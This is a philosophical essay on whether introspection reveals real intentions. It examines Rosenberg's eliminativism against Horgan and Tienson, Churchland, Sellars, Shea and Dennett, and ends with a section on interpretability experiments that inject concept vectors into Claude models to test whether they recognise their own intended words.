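Rosenberg fully accepts the first premise. He says that eliminativists have the feeling too and can shake it off only for a while. But he compares the feeling to pain. A woman with a sore foot feels the pain as being in her foot, and Rosenberg thinks she learned from other experiences to connect that feeling with that place. Ruth may likewise have learned to interpret some feeling as thinking of the tap.

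The second premise resembles the verificationists' complaint about private events, but Rosenberg uses it to question the evidence, not to show that the claim is meaningless. It has more force here than against ordinary reports of intention. Ruth's flatmate can see whether she goes to the kitchen as she said she would, but not whether the state that took her there was *about* the kitchen, because Rosenberg expects her to say and do the same things either way. But being unable to check introspection is no reason to think it wrong, just as a castaway has no reason to think her only thermometer wrong because she can't compare it with another. Rosenberg needs the third and fourth premises to give a reason for thinking introspection is wrong.

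### Dogs that dogs dog

For the fourth premise, Rosenberg borrows an exercise from his opponents in which people read aloud the sentence "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs." At first most people hear only noise. But "to dog" can mean to follow, and the sentence has the same structure as "Cats dogs chase catch mice". It means that dogs that other dogs follow also follow dogs. Reading the sentence again with this meaning in mind feels different, although the words are the same.

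Horgan and Tienson (2002) use the sentence to argue that people experience meaning as well as sound. They also ask us to imagine two people listening to a language that only one of them understands. Both hear the same sounds, but their experiences differ. Horgan and Tienson say that attitudes have a distinctive feel too, so that wondering whether rabbits have tails feels different from thinking that they do. If so, intending to fetch water presumably feels different from wondering whether to.

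Horgan and Tienson's view is a version of phenomenal intentionality, a type of theory that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality*, uses consciousness to explain how thoughts can be about things. They hold that some of a thought's content depends only on how the thought feels. This is a serious threat to Rosenberg because he accepts that people are conscious. If content can consist in a feeling, then by accepting that people have the feeling, he also accepts that their thoughts have content. He could avoid this only by denying that anyone feels anything.

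Rosenberg replies that the two readings differ only in the mental images, or other inner items, that go with them. Perhaps the second time you pictured one dog trotting behind another. He says the same about "Visiting relatives can be boring", which can be about relatives who visit or about going to visit relatives.

Horgan and Tienson had anticipated this reply. In their example, someone working in a woodshop reaches for a tool in a cabinet while deep in conversation about philosophy. They say there is something it is like for her to think that the tool is there, even though all her words are going into the conversation. They add that when people do think in words, they experience the words as meaning something, so the verbal imagery already has content.

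A report from one of Hurlburt's participants seems to support them. She was wondering whether her friend would bring the car or the truck, and reported no words or pictures. Rosenberg could doubt her report, but then he can hardly put much weight on his readers' reports that they noticed only some new images.

Both sides agree that the second reading feels different, but they disagree about how to classify the difference, and each asks the reader to settle the matter by introspection. By Rosenberg's own second premise, nobody else can check what the reader finds. So the exercise can't establish that thoughts lack content, although he says at one point that experiments of this kind reveal it. It can still challenge Horgan and Tienson's claim that nobody who pays attention can miss the feel of a thought's content. If an attentive reader is unsure whether she noticed a meaning or just a picture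 of two dogs, that claim is wrong. Rosenberg can point this out without trusting introspection himself, because he is only applying his opponents' own standard.

Bailey and Richards (2013), in *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality*, raise the separate objection that nobody has shown that feelings and content vary together in the way they must if feelings fix content. A few sentences feel different when people understand them differently, but this doesn't show that thoughts that feel the same always have the same content.

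Rosenberg's reply also leaves out the ability the reader gains from the explanation. Whatever she felt or pictured, she can now say whether the dogs with followers also do some following, which she couldn't say before. Rosenberg observes in a note that people attribute different contents to the same inner sounds when different behaviour follows them. Her new ability is therefore better evidence of understanding than either side's account of how the sentence feels, and an eliminativist still has to explain that ability.

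### Blindsight

In the book, Rosenberg's evidence for the third premise includes blindsight. People with this condition have damage to the primary visual cortex and say they see nothing in part of their visual field. If an experimenter shows them an object there and asks them to guess, they can often identify its colour or shape, or reach for it correctly. Rosenberg concludes that people can see things without being conscious of them. Hardly anything had seemed more obvious from introspection than that seeing requires consciousness, so he infers that introspection is a very unreliable source of knowledge about how minds work.

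Edward Feser (2012), in *Reading Rosenberg, Part VIII*, argues that the patient's reports about himself are true. The patient says that he has no visual experience of the object, and Rosenberg has to believe him, since otherwise this would not be a case of seeing without experience. The patient also says that he is guessing, and he is, because he is not aware of any evidence. The mistake is the general claim that all seeing requires conscious experience, which introspection alone could not establish. Feser compares the patient to a man who is hit in the back by a stone and says that it felt like a baseball. That report is true, and the man is wrong only if he concludes that a baseball hit him.

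Feser is right about the patient. Rosenberg can answer that he meant to discredit only what people conclude from introspection about how the mind works. But then blindsight doesn't count against Ruth, who says she is going to the kitchen and makes no claim about how her brain will get her there. It does count against anyone who infers what seeing or thinking is from how it feels, as Rosenberg's opponents do when they infer that thoughts have content from the feeling that they do.

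The case also shows less about normal sight than Rosenberg supposes. Some deaf people follow speech by reading lips, but that doesn't mean hearing does nothing when other people follow it. Feser adds that the patients could once see normally, and that their guessing may depend on having done so. Functionalists think that anything able to behave just as people do must be conscious. Blackmore says in *State of the Art* that they will describe the patient as having only vestigial abilities and correspondingly damaged experience.

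Rosenberg's other evidence includes Libet's results and visual illusions. *A Guide to Reality, Part 12*, a reader's summary of the chapter, gives the example of two circles that look different but aren't. A woman who says that the circles look different to her is right about her own mind. She would be wrong only if she said that they were different, and that would be a mistake about the circles. Rosenberg ends the chapter by saying that consciousness "can be wrong about almost everything it tells us about ourselves". Perhaps it can, but that doesn't show that it is often wrong.

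### A broken gauge and an empty tank

Rosenberg concludes that self-reports should not be the foundation of a theory of cognition, and that the beliefs and intentions people report do not exist. People can accept the first conclusion without accepting the second.

Premises 2 to 4 concern only the reliability of introspection. If they are true, the feeling that thoughts are about things is poor evidence that they are, which is step 5, but thoughts might still be about things. Similarly, a fuel gauge that always points to full doesn't show that the tank is empty. Only premise 6 concerns whether thoughts are about things. Rosenberg supports it with research on how brains store information. He had earlier argued for something similar on philosophical grounds, claiming in a 2009 piece for the National Humanities Center that one arrangement of matter cannot be about another just because of its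 structure, location or causes. Someone who rejects both arguments has no reason to accept the second conclusion, that thoughts are not about things, however unreliable introspection is.

Rosenberg sometimes argues only for the first conclusion, as in his *New York Times* essay "Why You Don't Know Your Own Mind" (title given in Pasanek 2016). According to the long extracts in a blog post, *at last a rational thinker at the stone* (2016), he adopted Carruthers's view that self-consciousness is mind reading directed at oneself, and concluded that people's access to their own thoughts is as indirect and fallible as their access to anyone else's. But a person can misread her thoughts only if she has some, and Carruthers himself accepts that people have beliefs and make decisions. Evidence for his theory therefore supports the first conclusion but not the second.

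Irvine and Sprevak (2018), in *Eliminativism about consciousness*, distinguish eliminativists who deny that something exists from those who want scientists to stop talking about it. The physicist Ernst Mach, for example, denied that atoms exist but thought physicists should keep talking about them because doing so helped them make predictions. Rosenberg's first conclusion is weaker than either kind of eliminativism. A psychologist who accepts it can still make intentions central to her theory, provided she has evidence for them besides people's own reports, such as their behaviour.

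### Treating reports as data

Daniel Dennett proposed a method, heterophenomenology, that suits someone who accepts only the first conclusion. The name roughly means studying another person's experience from the outside. *The empirical case against introspection* (Peels, 2016) describes it as a method in which researchers treat what people say about their experiences as data to explain, and do not rely on introspection itself.

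Suppose Ruth says, "I decided to get some water, and then I got up." A researcher records this as something she believes about herself, then looks for the best explanation of her saying it. She may have decided and then got up, or she may have got up first and assumed afterwards that she must have decided. Her statement doesn't settle which happened, but it is still evidence, because a good theory of Ruth has to explain why she made it. A historian can treat a ship's log that mentions a sea monster in the same way. If he finds out that the crew had met a whale, he can explain the entry without believing it or accusing the captain of lying.

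The researcher may well end up agreeing with Ruth, by inferring her intention from the evidence much as a juror would. He has good reason to think she intended to fetch water if that best explains her words, the glass in her hand and her annoyance at finding the tap dry.

Peels finds it odd that Dennett gives people complete authority over how things seem to them while calling introspection unreliable, since how things seem is one of the things people introspect. Dennett's method doesn't need that authority, because a researcher only has to explain why someone says things seem a certain way.

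Rosenberg would find the method harder to use, because it begins with people's beliefs about themselves. He would have to describe the data as sounds, but "I'm off to the kitchen" and "Just getting some water" have very little in common as sounds. A researcher counts them as similar reports because he knows what they mean. Dennett denied that there are qualia, the private inner feels that many philosophers think experiences have, but Irvine and Sprevak note that someone who denies qualia can still say that people *believe* they have them. Rosenberg can't say that people falsely believe their thoughts are about things. Instead, he calls this aboutness an illusion, and asks readers to understand "illusion" as behaviour that fails to correspond to the environment.

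### Hard cases and easy cases

Heterophenomenologists don't take introspection on trust, but some philosophers think the evidence against it is much weaker than its critics suppose. Peels examines five empirical arguments that people are unreliable about their phenomenal states (how things look, sound or otherwise seem to them). He mentions Rosenberg as a defender of the view that only the natural sciences give reliable knowledge, and says its supporters often appeal to the failures of introspection.

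One of the five arguments comes from experiments by Anthony Marcel. People watched for a slight increase in light and blinked, pressed a button or said yes if they felt it come on. In the seventh and eighth blocks of 40 trials, they reported 78% of the lights by blinking but only 58% aloud. When there was no light, they still reported one on 30% of trials by blinking and 40% aloud. Often a person reported a light by blinking but not by button on the same trial. When Marcel asked people to guess, they reported 80% of the lights aloud, with 25% false alarms, which looks like a mild form of blindsight in people with healthy brains.

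Peels reasonably replies that anyone's reports will become unreliable if an experimenter makes the light hard enough to see. He also suggests that preparing to blink may help people see the light, in which case the way they report changes what they experience, and each report may be true. This second reply has trouble with the trials on which a person's blink and hand responses conflicted, because that person would have to have the experience and lack it at the same moment. Marcel thought that this interpretation calls into question whether a single subject has the experiences and reports them.

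Even if Peels is right about all five arguments, Rosenberg would lose only some of his evidence for the third premise. Peels lists intentions separately from phenomenal states and defends only people's knowledge of how things seem. Rosenberg agrees that thoughts *seem* to be about things. The two could therefore agree about everything in Ruth's experience and still disagree about whether she intends anything.

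Tim Bayne's objection bears more directly on intentions. He is responding to Eric Schwitzgebel, who argues that people are often badly wrong about their current experience. If you try to picture the front of your house, for example, you may be unable to say how much of it you can picture at once, or whether the edges of the image have any colour. Bayne accepts that such questions are hard, but he objects to drawing conclusions about all introspection from them, since Schwitzgebel admits that other cases are easy. We need to know what makes the hard cases hard before we generalise from them.

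Bayne makes a further point about an experiment that Dennett made popular. A person stares straight ahead, holds a playing card out to one side at arm's length, and moves it slowly towards the centre. Most people are surprised at how close to the centre the card has to come before they can tell a jack from a queen. Their general belief that they saw a wide area in sharp detail was probably wrong. But during the test they correctly say that they can't make out the card, and the test refutes the general belief only if we trust those reports.

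Ruth's report that she is going to the kitchen looks like an easy case. Her intention is likely to last until she gets there, unlike a mental image that shifts as she examines it, and other people can check what she says against what she does. Bayne argues that if a mismatch between reports and abilities counts against introspection, a match should count in its favour. Rosenberg can reply that an answer may feel easy and still be false, as P.S.'s answer about the shovel was. This is a good reply to someone who relies on the feeling of ease, but it does not explain why Ruth so regularly goes where she says she will. The best explanation is that her reports depend on some state that takes her there.

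So the first conclusion is well supported for what people say about the causes, timing and mechanisms of their decisions, but much less well supported for what they say they are about to do. This doesn't weaken the second conclusion, because Rosenberg can accept that Ruth's reports depend on a state that takes her to the kitchen while denying that the state is about the kitchen.

### Refuting eliminativism from an armchair

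Some philosophers think introspection alone can show that Rosenberg is wrong. William Lycan writes that we know there are propositional attitudes because we introspect them in ourselves. If Ruth knows by introspection that she is judging that water is wet, then there is at least one judgment, and eliminativism is false.

In *Eliminativism and Reading One's Own Mind*, Parent (2022), who is undecided about eliminativism, considers Descartes's point that anyone who doubts that he is doubting is thereby doubting. Parent argues that this doesn't refute eliminativism. He thinks it shows at most that nobody can rationally doubt that he is doubting. An eliminativist accepts that, because she thinks nobody doubts anything. She rejects only the step from the impossibility of doubt to certainty, since certainty is another propositional attitude.

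The Cartesian may still argue that even if Descartes is dreaming, it appears to him that he is sitting by a fire, and that this appearance represents something. Frankish (2025), in *Consciousness is not what it seems*, rejects the tempting idea that we can be wrong about the world but not about how it seems. Parent objects that the Cartesian's argument assumes what it should prove, because an eliminativist denies that there are appearances of this kind. But he thinks the eliminativist should explain why people feel so sure of them, and he offers an explanation.

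On this account, other speakers train a child until facing a fire puts her in a state that inclines her to say "I am sitting by the fire". Her brain can detect that state without any thought about it, as a metal detector detects a coin. Further training inclines her to say "It appears to me that I am sitting by the fire" whenever her brain detects such a state. She thinks she is describing an appearance, but she is only responding to her own inclination to say that she is sitting by the fire.

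Parent also explains why someone can't imagine being wrong about how things appear to her. People hardly ever say "It appears that it appears". He suggests that when someone detects a readiness to say "It appears that I am by the fire", she is ready to say the same thing again. Speakers treat that readiness as enough to make the statement true, so anyone who says it sincerely will count as correct. Parent replies that speakers can all agree on when to say something and still be wrong. If the ancient Greeks agreed that "Zeus is near" was true whenever they heard thunder, their agreement did not make it true.

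He concedes that people can usually trust introspection when they tell a doctor where it hurts. He thinks we could have evolved to be reliable about hunger and pain, but that there was no selection pressure to be reliable about whether propositional attitudes exist. This distinction is hard to maintain for intentions. "I'm getting some water" is as everyday a remark as "my foot hurts", and if it truly describes what Ruth intends, then at least one intention exists. Parent's eliminativist therefore has to say that such remarks are useful signals of what people will do but false descriptions of their minds.

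Parent's account extends naturally to intentions. Some state inclines Ruth to say "I'll go to the kitchen" and starts her walking. Her brain detects that state, and she says "I intend to go to the kitchen". This is close to Byrne's rule for getting from "I will" to "I intend". Byrne thinks the rule gives people knowledge, while the eliminativist thinks it always leads them into error. Ruth's report is grounded on both accounts, but they differ on whether the state behind it is an intention.

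When people learned that lightning is an electrical discharge, they kept believing in lightning but stopped believing that Zeus threw it. Ruth can't tell by introspection whether her intention is more like the lightning, which exists, or more like Zeus, who doesn't, because she would feel and say the same things in either case. The answer depends on what a state must do to be about a kitchen, and whether anything in her brain does it.

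## Whether there are any intentions to report

Intentions may turn out not to exist. In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, Paul Churchland (1981) argued that beliefs, desires and intentions belong to a theory of human behaviour that is probably false and that neuroscience will eventually replace.

The theory is folk psychology, which people use to explain and predict one another's behaviour. Churchland thinks they could not do so without general laws, however rough. One of his examples is that someone who hopes for something, and then finds out that it has happened, will be pleased. Another is that someone who wants a result, and believes that a certain act will bring it about, will do that act if she can, unless she has conflicting desires or prefers another way. If Ruth wants water and believes the kitchen tap works, we can predict that she will go to the kitchen.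 Churchland compares this with physics. A physicist relates numbers, dividing the force on a body by its mass to find its acceleration, while someone who predicts Ruth's behaviour relates propositions.

Churchland has three complaints about folk psychology. It explains very little about sleep, mental illness, memory, or how a fielder runs to the right spot to catch a ball. It has also stagnated. People once explained the wind and the sea by their anger, but have since had to limit such explanations to people and the higher animals, and these explanations are hardly better than those Sophocles used. Finally, it fits poorly with the rest of science. Physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience support one another, but none of them contains anything like a belief or a desire. Churchland says alchemy must have looked much the same when chemistry was taking shape. He concludes only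 that we should take seriously the possibility that folk psychology is false.

The first complaint is weak where intentions are concerned, since a theory can be right about why Ruth went to the kitchen without explaining why she sleeps. The charge of stagnation is out of date, though Rosenberg repeats it, saying that nobody has made the theory's laws more precise or identified what interferes with them. Psychologists have measured how much people's behaviour changes when their intentions do, and have found that forgetting and distraction interfere less when people plan when and where they will act. These are modest improvements to folk psychology. The third complaint is the most serious.

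Van der Burg and Eardley (2000), in *Does the Man on the Clapham Omnibus have a Labcoat*, call Churchland's argument valid but reject its premise that folk psychology is an empirical theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*, eliminativists don't need that premise. They need only say that people have a concept of intention and that nothing has the properties it ascribes. This leaves open how much of the concept must be wrong before we should conclude that there are no intentions. People were also wrong about much about lightning, but they kept believing that it exists.

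### How Dick learned to report his thoughts

Ruth may protest that she isn't applying a theory when she says where she is going. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), Wilfrid Sellars tells a story that explains how she could be applying one without noticing.

Sellars imagines ancestors who can talk only about things that everyone can observe. They can describe what a person does, what he would do if someone provoked him, and what his words mean, but they have no concept of an unspoken thought. A genius called Jones notices that people behave intelligently even when they are silent. He proposes that speaking aloud is the last stage of a process that begins with something like speech inside the person, and that the process can stop before the person speaks. Jones calls these inner events thoughts. Like spoken words, they are about things, but they make no sound and no hidden tongue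 produces them.

At first people apply Jones's theory only on the evidence of behaviour. If Tom sees Dick covering the firewood, he may say that Dick is thinking it will rain. Dick can draw the same conclusion from what he himself is doing. Jones then trains him. When Dick says "I am thinking that it will rain", Jones applauds if Dick's behaviour supports the statement and frowns if it doesn't. Eventually Dick can report his thoughts fairly reliably without observing his behaviour. Sellars calls this privileged access, though he denies that it is infallible.

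Ruth may have learned to report her intentions in a similar way. When a small child says she is going to share her biscuits and then runs off with them, adults correct her, and after some years of this she can say what she is going to do without checking. Churchland describes an introspective judgment as a learned habit of responding to one's inner states with the concepts of a theory. If the theory is false, the habit will produce false reports, however immediate they feel. For example, people who believed that the stars were fixed to a sphere seemed simply to see it turning around them when they looked up.

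Tripodi's *Revisiting the Myth of Jones* restates the story as a conditional argument: if people with certain abilities learned a certain theory and had certain training, they would acquire the concept of a thought. So the story shows only how people could have acquired the concept. The training doesn't make the reports false, either. A doctor who has learned to read X-rays sees at a glance that a bone is broken, and she is right if it is. Sellars himself thought that the everyday framework was correct. His story removes one defence of intentions, that people observe them without the help of any theory, but it doesn't show whether the theory is true.

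### What is in a rat's brain

Rosenberg thinks neuroscientists now have a better theory, at least for rats. He relies on work that won John O'Keefe, May-Britt Moser and Edvard Moser a Nobel Prize in 2014. Place cells in a rat's hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, fire when the rat is at particular locations. They combine signals from the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, where grid cells and other neurons respond to the layout of the space and the rat's direction and speed. A scientist who knows which place cells are firing can tell where the rat is.

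Rosenberg says the scientist can also tell where the rat is going. The rat's brain stores a route as the same sequence of firings that occurred when the rat ran it, compressed about a hundredfold and sometimes reversed. When the rat has to choose between paths, these sequences return to the hippocampus and combine with activity in other cells that reflects past rewards and punishments. By reading these patterns, the scientist can predict which path the rat will take, even if she knows nothing about its past.

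Rosenberg argues that she has found only cells firing in a certain order and with a certain strength. The cells do for the rat what a belief about its location would do, but nothing in them is about a location. Human brains contain the same types of cell in a similar arrangement, so he infers that people have no beliefs either, and the same reasoning would apply to intentions. The activity that predicts the rat's path is the nearest thing in his example to an intention, because Rosenberg says that it helps to determine what the rat does. If it only predicted the path, it would be more like an expectation.

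The philosopher Nicholas Shea has studied what neuroscientists mean when they say that such cells "represent" a place, and Rosenberg accepts his account as accurate. As Rosenberg sets it out, two conditions are enough for an animal's inner state to have content. First, the animal must reliably achieve some outcome because natural selection, learning or the outcome's contribution to its survival has stabilised the process that produces the outcome. Second, the inner state must either correlate with a feature of the animal's surroundings or have a structure that corresponds to that of the surroundings, and this relation must help explain why the animal succeeds.

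Suppose a cell fires when a rat reaches a fork in a maze, and the firing makes the rat turn left, towards some food. The rat has learned this over many trials. The correlation between the cell's firing and the rat's being at the fork explains why turning left when the cell fires gets the rat fed. On Shea's account, the firing therefore represents that the rat is at the fork. This also lets us explain mistakes. If the cell fires ten centimetres too early, the rat turns into a wall because its brain has misrepresented where it is.

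Rosenberg says that the neurons "do not map the space in any sense", because there is no physical isomorphism between them and the space. Even if that is so, the correlation still holds. There may well be a correspondence of structure too. Cells that stand for neighbouring places need not be neighbours in the brain, but their structure corresponds to that of a route if their stored firings follow the order of the places along it. Rosenberg himself says that the brain stores routes as sequences.

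Rosenberg and Shea therefore agree about which cells fire, what their firing correlates with, and why that helps the rat. They disagree about whether standing in this relation to a place gives a state content. Rosenberg says it does not, because the beliefs and desires of folk psychology have meanings that the person can grasp, and they combine to produce action because their contents are relevant to one another. Shea admits that his account leaves out consciousness, a person's justification for what she thinks, her giving of reasons to others, and a sentence-like structure, all of which matter when we explain people. Rosenberg takes this as a tacit admission that neuroscience does nothing to vindicate beliefs and desires.

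But failing to vindicate them doesn't show that they don't exist. If content requires only what Shea says, the rat's cells have it. If it also requires reasons and sentences, the cells probably lack it, but then the rat is a poor guide to Ruth, who gives reasons and speaks in sentences. Rosenberg can reply that her brain is made of the same kinds of cell, but that doesn't show that it has the same limits. A computer can store a letter and a pocket calculator can't, even though both may contain the same kinds of transistor.

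The evidence from rats therefore doesn't settle whether Ruth has any intentions. If Shea is right, a state of her brain could be about the kitchen because it guides her there. Someone would still have to find that state and explain how it combines with her thirst and her belief about the tap.

### Whether eliminativists can state their view

Many philosophers think they can reject eliminativism without evidence about the brain. On a simple version of their objection, a sentence is meaningless unless it expresses somebody's belief, so anyone who denies that there are beliefs is saying something meaningless. Churchland replies that this assumes the theory of meaning that eliminativists reject. He borrows a parallel from Patricia Churchland. In the seventeenth century, someone might have argued that a person who denies that vital spirit exists must have none himself, and so must be dead and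 unable to deny anything.

The parallel works against the simple version, but Paul Boghossian has a better one. In Sellars's story, people can discuss what their words mean before anyone has the concept of a thought, so an eliminativist might hope to give up thoughts but keep meaningful sentences. Boghossian argued in 1990 that this is impossible. Rosenberg presents the argument roughly as follows.

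1. For a belief to have content is for there to be conditions under which it would be true.
2. Sentences have content in the same sense.
3. The best arguments against mental content are arguments against content of any kind, so they apply equally to sentences.
4. So if those arguments succeed, no sentence is true or false, including "There are no beliefs".

This argument does not assume that words get their meanings from beliefs. Rosenberg accepts that eliminativists must deny that sentences have truth conditions. He tries to show that language could work without them, using the signalling games that David Lewis devised and Brian Skyrms developed.

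In a very simple case, a bird in a tree can see whether food is to the left or right of a hedge, and the two sides are equally likely. It can make one of two calls, "kik" or "kaa". A bird on the ground can't see the food, but hears the call and goes left or right. If it finds the food, both birds eat.

The bird in the tree has four possible rules. It can always call "kik", always call "kaa", call "kik" for left and "kaa" for right, or do the reverse. The bird on the ground also has four. It can always go left, always go right, go left for "kik" and right for "kaa", or do the reverse. Of the 16 combinations, two succeed every time, two fail every time, and the other 12 succeed half the time.

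The birds can reach one of the two perfect combinations without understanding anything. Suppose they begin by choosing at random, and each becomes more likely to repeat whatever it did just before eating. We can model this by giving the first bird a bag of tokens for each side of the hedge, and the second a bag for each call. Every bag starts with one token for each option. Each bird draws a token to decide what to do, and after a success returns it with another of the same kind.

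Say the food is on the left, the first bird calls "kik", the second goes left, and they eat. When the food is next on the left, the first bird will call "kik" with probability 2/3, and a bird that hears "kik" will go left with probability 2/3. The chance of success is now:

Food on the left: (2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/2) = 0.61

Food on the right: (1/2 × 1/3) + (1/2 × 1/2) = 0.42

The average is about 0.51, slightly above the initial 0.5, and further successes tend to raise it until the birds rarely fail. Rosenberg credits Skyrms with showing, through proofs and computer simulations, that such systems can evolve even among microorganisms. Once the birds have settled on "kik" for left, hearing it raises the probability that the food is on the left from 0.5 to 1. Rosenberg grants that the call carries information, but only in the sense that it changes a probability.

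The game gives Rosenberg a good answer to anyone who thinks noises can be useful signals only if somebody already has thoughts to express. But it doesn't separate describing from directing, a distinction that matters for intentions. We could translate "kik" as "The food is on the left" or as "Go left", and nothing in the game favours either translation. Anscombe's detective uses his list to record what happens, while the shopper uses his to decide what to buy. A more complicated game might separate the two uses, for instance by giving the second bird several things to do with the information.

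The game also doesn't distinguish a correct signal from a useful one. Suppose another call makes birds flee from hawks. A bird that flees loses a minute's feeding, but one that ignores a hawk may die, so the call could spread even if it were a false alarm nineteen times out of twenty. Rosenberg particularly needs this distinction because he thinks colour words and folk psychology helped our ancestors survive although they misdescribe the world. If all he can say for a sentence is that it coordinates behaviour, he can't say that "Ruth intends to fetch water" is wrong and his own theory is right.

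Shea could use the same birds to show how signals come to have content, rather than how animals do without it. "Kik" correlates with food on the left, and the correlation explains why the birds eat, so by his standard the signal has content.

Rosenberg also appeals to deflationary theories of truth, on which calling a sentence true adds nothing to it. To say that "Snow is white" is true is just to say that snow is white. An eliminativist who calls his view true would then just be repeating it, without claiming that it has any special relation to the world.

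Boghossian had already objected to this move. On a deflationary theory, a sentence needs only to be meaningful and have the right grammatical form to have truth conditions, so "Ruth intends to fetch water" would have them. Anyone who denies this must therefore think that truth is something more than the deflationary theory says. Rosenberg answers that Boghossian is too confident that there is a coherent account of truth as a real property. If a man says "What I am now saying is false", his statement seems to be false if it is true and true if it is false, and philosophers have not agreed on a solution.

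The paradox is a good reason not to rely too heavily on any one theory of truth, but it doesn't help an eliminativist explain what is right about his own theory. Rosenberg concedes that deflationism makes it harder for eliminativists to say why natural science is better than folk psychology. He proposes as a placeholder that some property, which he calls being "eurt" ("true" backwards), must explain why successful scientific theories predict so well, and that eliminativists should look for it. If this property turns out to be a match between what a theory claims and how things are, it will involve content, which they deny exists. If it is only success in prediction, folk psychology has some of it too, since it correctly predicts that Ruth will turn up where she said she would.

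Boghossian's argument does not prove that there is content. A man who says aloud "Nobody is speaking" refutes himself, but there are still times when nobody is speaking. In the same way, the world might contain no content even though nobody could truly say so. But Rosenberg wants to persuade people with evidence, so he needs a sense in which evidence can support one claim over another, and so far he has only promised to find one.

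### Intentions that people can be wrong about

We can accept that people know their own minds badly and still believe that they have intentions. Daniel Dennett does so using what he calls the intentional stance. We take this stance towards something when we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it should believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. According to Churchland, Dennett thinks that folk psychology describes an ideal of rationality, and that people come close enough to it, apart from occasional lapses, for the description to be accurate as well as useful.

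On this approach, a person intends something if crediting her with the intention makes good sense of her behaviour. So the man who moved his savings and turned down next year's projects may intend to leave his firm even if he sincerely denies it. A scan that found no sentence about leaving in his brain wouldn't count against this either.

Churchland thinks a similar defence could have saved alchemy. Alchemists believed that a spirit called mercury made metals shine and melt. An alchemist might say that "having the spirit of mercury" just means being in whatever state makes a substance shine and melt, and that chemists therefore can't refute him. Churchland aims this argument at functionalists, who define mental states by what they do, but it is a fair challenge to Dennett too.

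Churchland says that alchemists owed their success mainly to practical skills they had learned as apprentices, and little to their theory. Folk psychology does better in this respect, because if Ruth tells a stranger on the phone that she will be under the station clock at eight on Saturday, he can find her there without any previous experience of her. Rosenberg grants that folk psychology is the best way to predict what a few people nearby will do over short periods, but he denies that its usefulness makes it true. Dennett's approach makes it harder to say what Ruth's report depends on, since a pattern of behaviour that includes what she does next Saturday can't cause what she says today. But the brain state that will lead her to the station could cause it, and that may be all a grounded report needs.

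Unnsteinsson (2017), in *Saying without Knowing What or How*, defends the view that a speaker's intention determines what she means. Suppose a man with a fishing rod says "Meet me at the bank", meaning the place where he keeps his money, and his friend goes to the river. On this view, the friend has misunderstood him, although the man is to blame for not noticing how his words would sound. Philosophers who hold this view have usually assumed that speakers know their own intentions. Unnsteinsson thinks they can drop the assumption, because what a speaker means depends on what she intends, not on what she believes she intends.

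Some phonologists credit speakers with intentions they would not recognise. On their theory, a person who says "cats" or "children" intends to produce a plural morpheme, a part of a word that carries its own meaning, even though she may never have heard of morphemes. Critics can say that this is only a way of describing unconscious processing, so Unnsteinsson also gives examples of ordinary intentions that are hidden from the speaker. In one, a man arguing about immigration says that the Polish are hard-working. He may intend to imply that other immigrants are not, but sincerely believe he intended no such thing, because he likes to think of himself as unprejudiced.

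Unnsteinsson draws on Carruthers and on psychologists who distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slower, reflective thinking. He suggests that a person can have an automatic intention with one content and a conscious intention with another. This would not persuade Rosenberg, because Unnsteinsson assumes that speakers have intentions.

In Unnsteinsson's most detailed example, which he invented, a hypnotist tells Beatrix that she is taking her daughter's money box to the bank to make a deposit, and that she should ask Abigail to come along when they meet. Beatrix comes out of the trance near a river where she and Abigail often fish, holding both the money box and a fishing rod. She tells Abigail that she is going to the bank. Unnsteinsson thinks she might believe that she means the river bank while actually meaning the financial one. He admits that we could also say that her conscious intention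 has replaced the one the hypnotist gave her. Her next actions could help us decide. If she goes to the bank in town and wonders why Abigail hasn't come, she probably meant that bank.

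## Language models asked what they meant and why

Nobody can look inside Beatrix's head for the intention the hypnotist put there, so Abigail has to wait and see which bank Beatrix goes to. Researchers who study large language models, by contrast, can put something into the network themselves, ask the model about it, and compare the answer with what they put in.

A language model works on text broken into tokens, which are mostly words or parts of words. For each token, the model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises the list in a series of steps called layers. The last layer turns the list into a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one of those tokens at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Anyone who runs the model can record the activations at any layer, or change them and let the computation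 continue.

Lindsey (2026) used this method to test Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To find activations that represent bread, he gave a model the request "Tell me about bread", recorded the activations just before its reply, and subtracted the average for 100 other words. Suppose the activations were only three numbers, and the bread request produced 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4, while the average was 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The difference, 0.1, 0.6 and −0.1, is the concept vector for bread. Injecting it at strength 2 means doubling it and adding the result, 0.2, 1.2 and −0.2, to the activations while the model processes unrelated text. A strong enough injection makes the model start writing about bread.

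Surgeons who stimulate a patient's brain also know what caused the urge she reports, but they can't repeat the same moment without the current. Lindsey could give a model the same words with and without an injection.

### Did you mean to say "bread"?

In the experiment that comes closest to testing intention, Lindsey showed a model a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and asked what word came to mind. He then filled in the model's reply himself with an unrelated word, such as "bread". This is possible because a conversation with a language model is a transcript, and the model continues whatever transcript it receives. Lindsey then asked the model whether it had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. It usually answered that it was an accident, so it did better than most people did with the switched photographs.

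He then repeated the test but injected the vector for bread while Claude Opus 4.1 was processing the sentence, before the word "bread" appeared. The model became less likely to call the word an accident. In one example it said it had meant the word and explained why bread had come to mind, then backed away from the explanation because it was so odd.

Lindsey used 50 sentence-word pairs and several controls. Injecting the vector for a random word did not have the same effect, so tampering alone did not explain the result. Injecting the right vector later, during the question about whether the word was an accident, didn't work either. The model could still copy out the original sentence, so injecting "bread" had not overwritten the sentence about the painting.

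The effect was largest in Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4, the most capable of the nine released models Lindsey tested. Many of the others showed a smaller effect. All nine predate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Lindsey gives the effect sizes only in graphs. These sizes are best cases, because he used the layer and strength that produced the biggest change in each model. He also counted a reply as claiming the word even if the model later took the claim back.

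### A prior intention or a good fit

The model could have answered Lindsey's question by going back to the sentence about the painting and working out afresh what it would have said, or by using the results of its earlier processing, including its prediction of the next word. The injection changed the earlier processing but not the text, so the experiment favours the second explanation. Lindsey suggests that certain attention heads, which are parts of the network that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, compare the word that appeared with the word the model had been about to produce.

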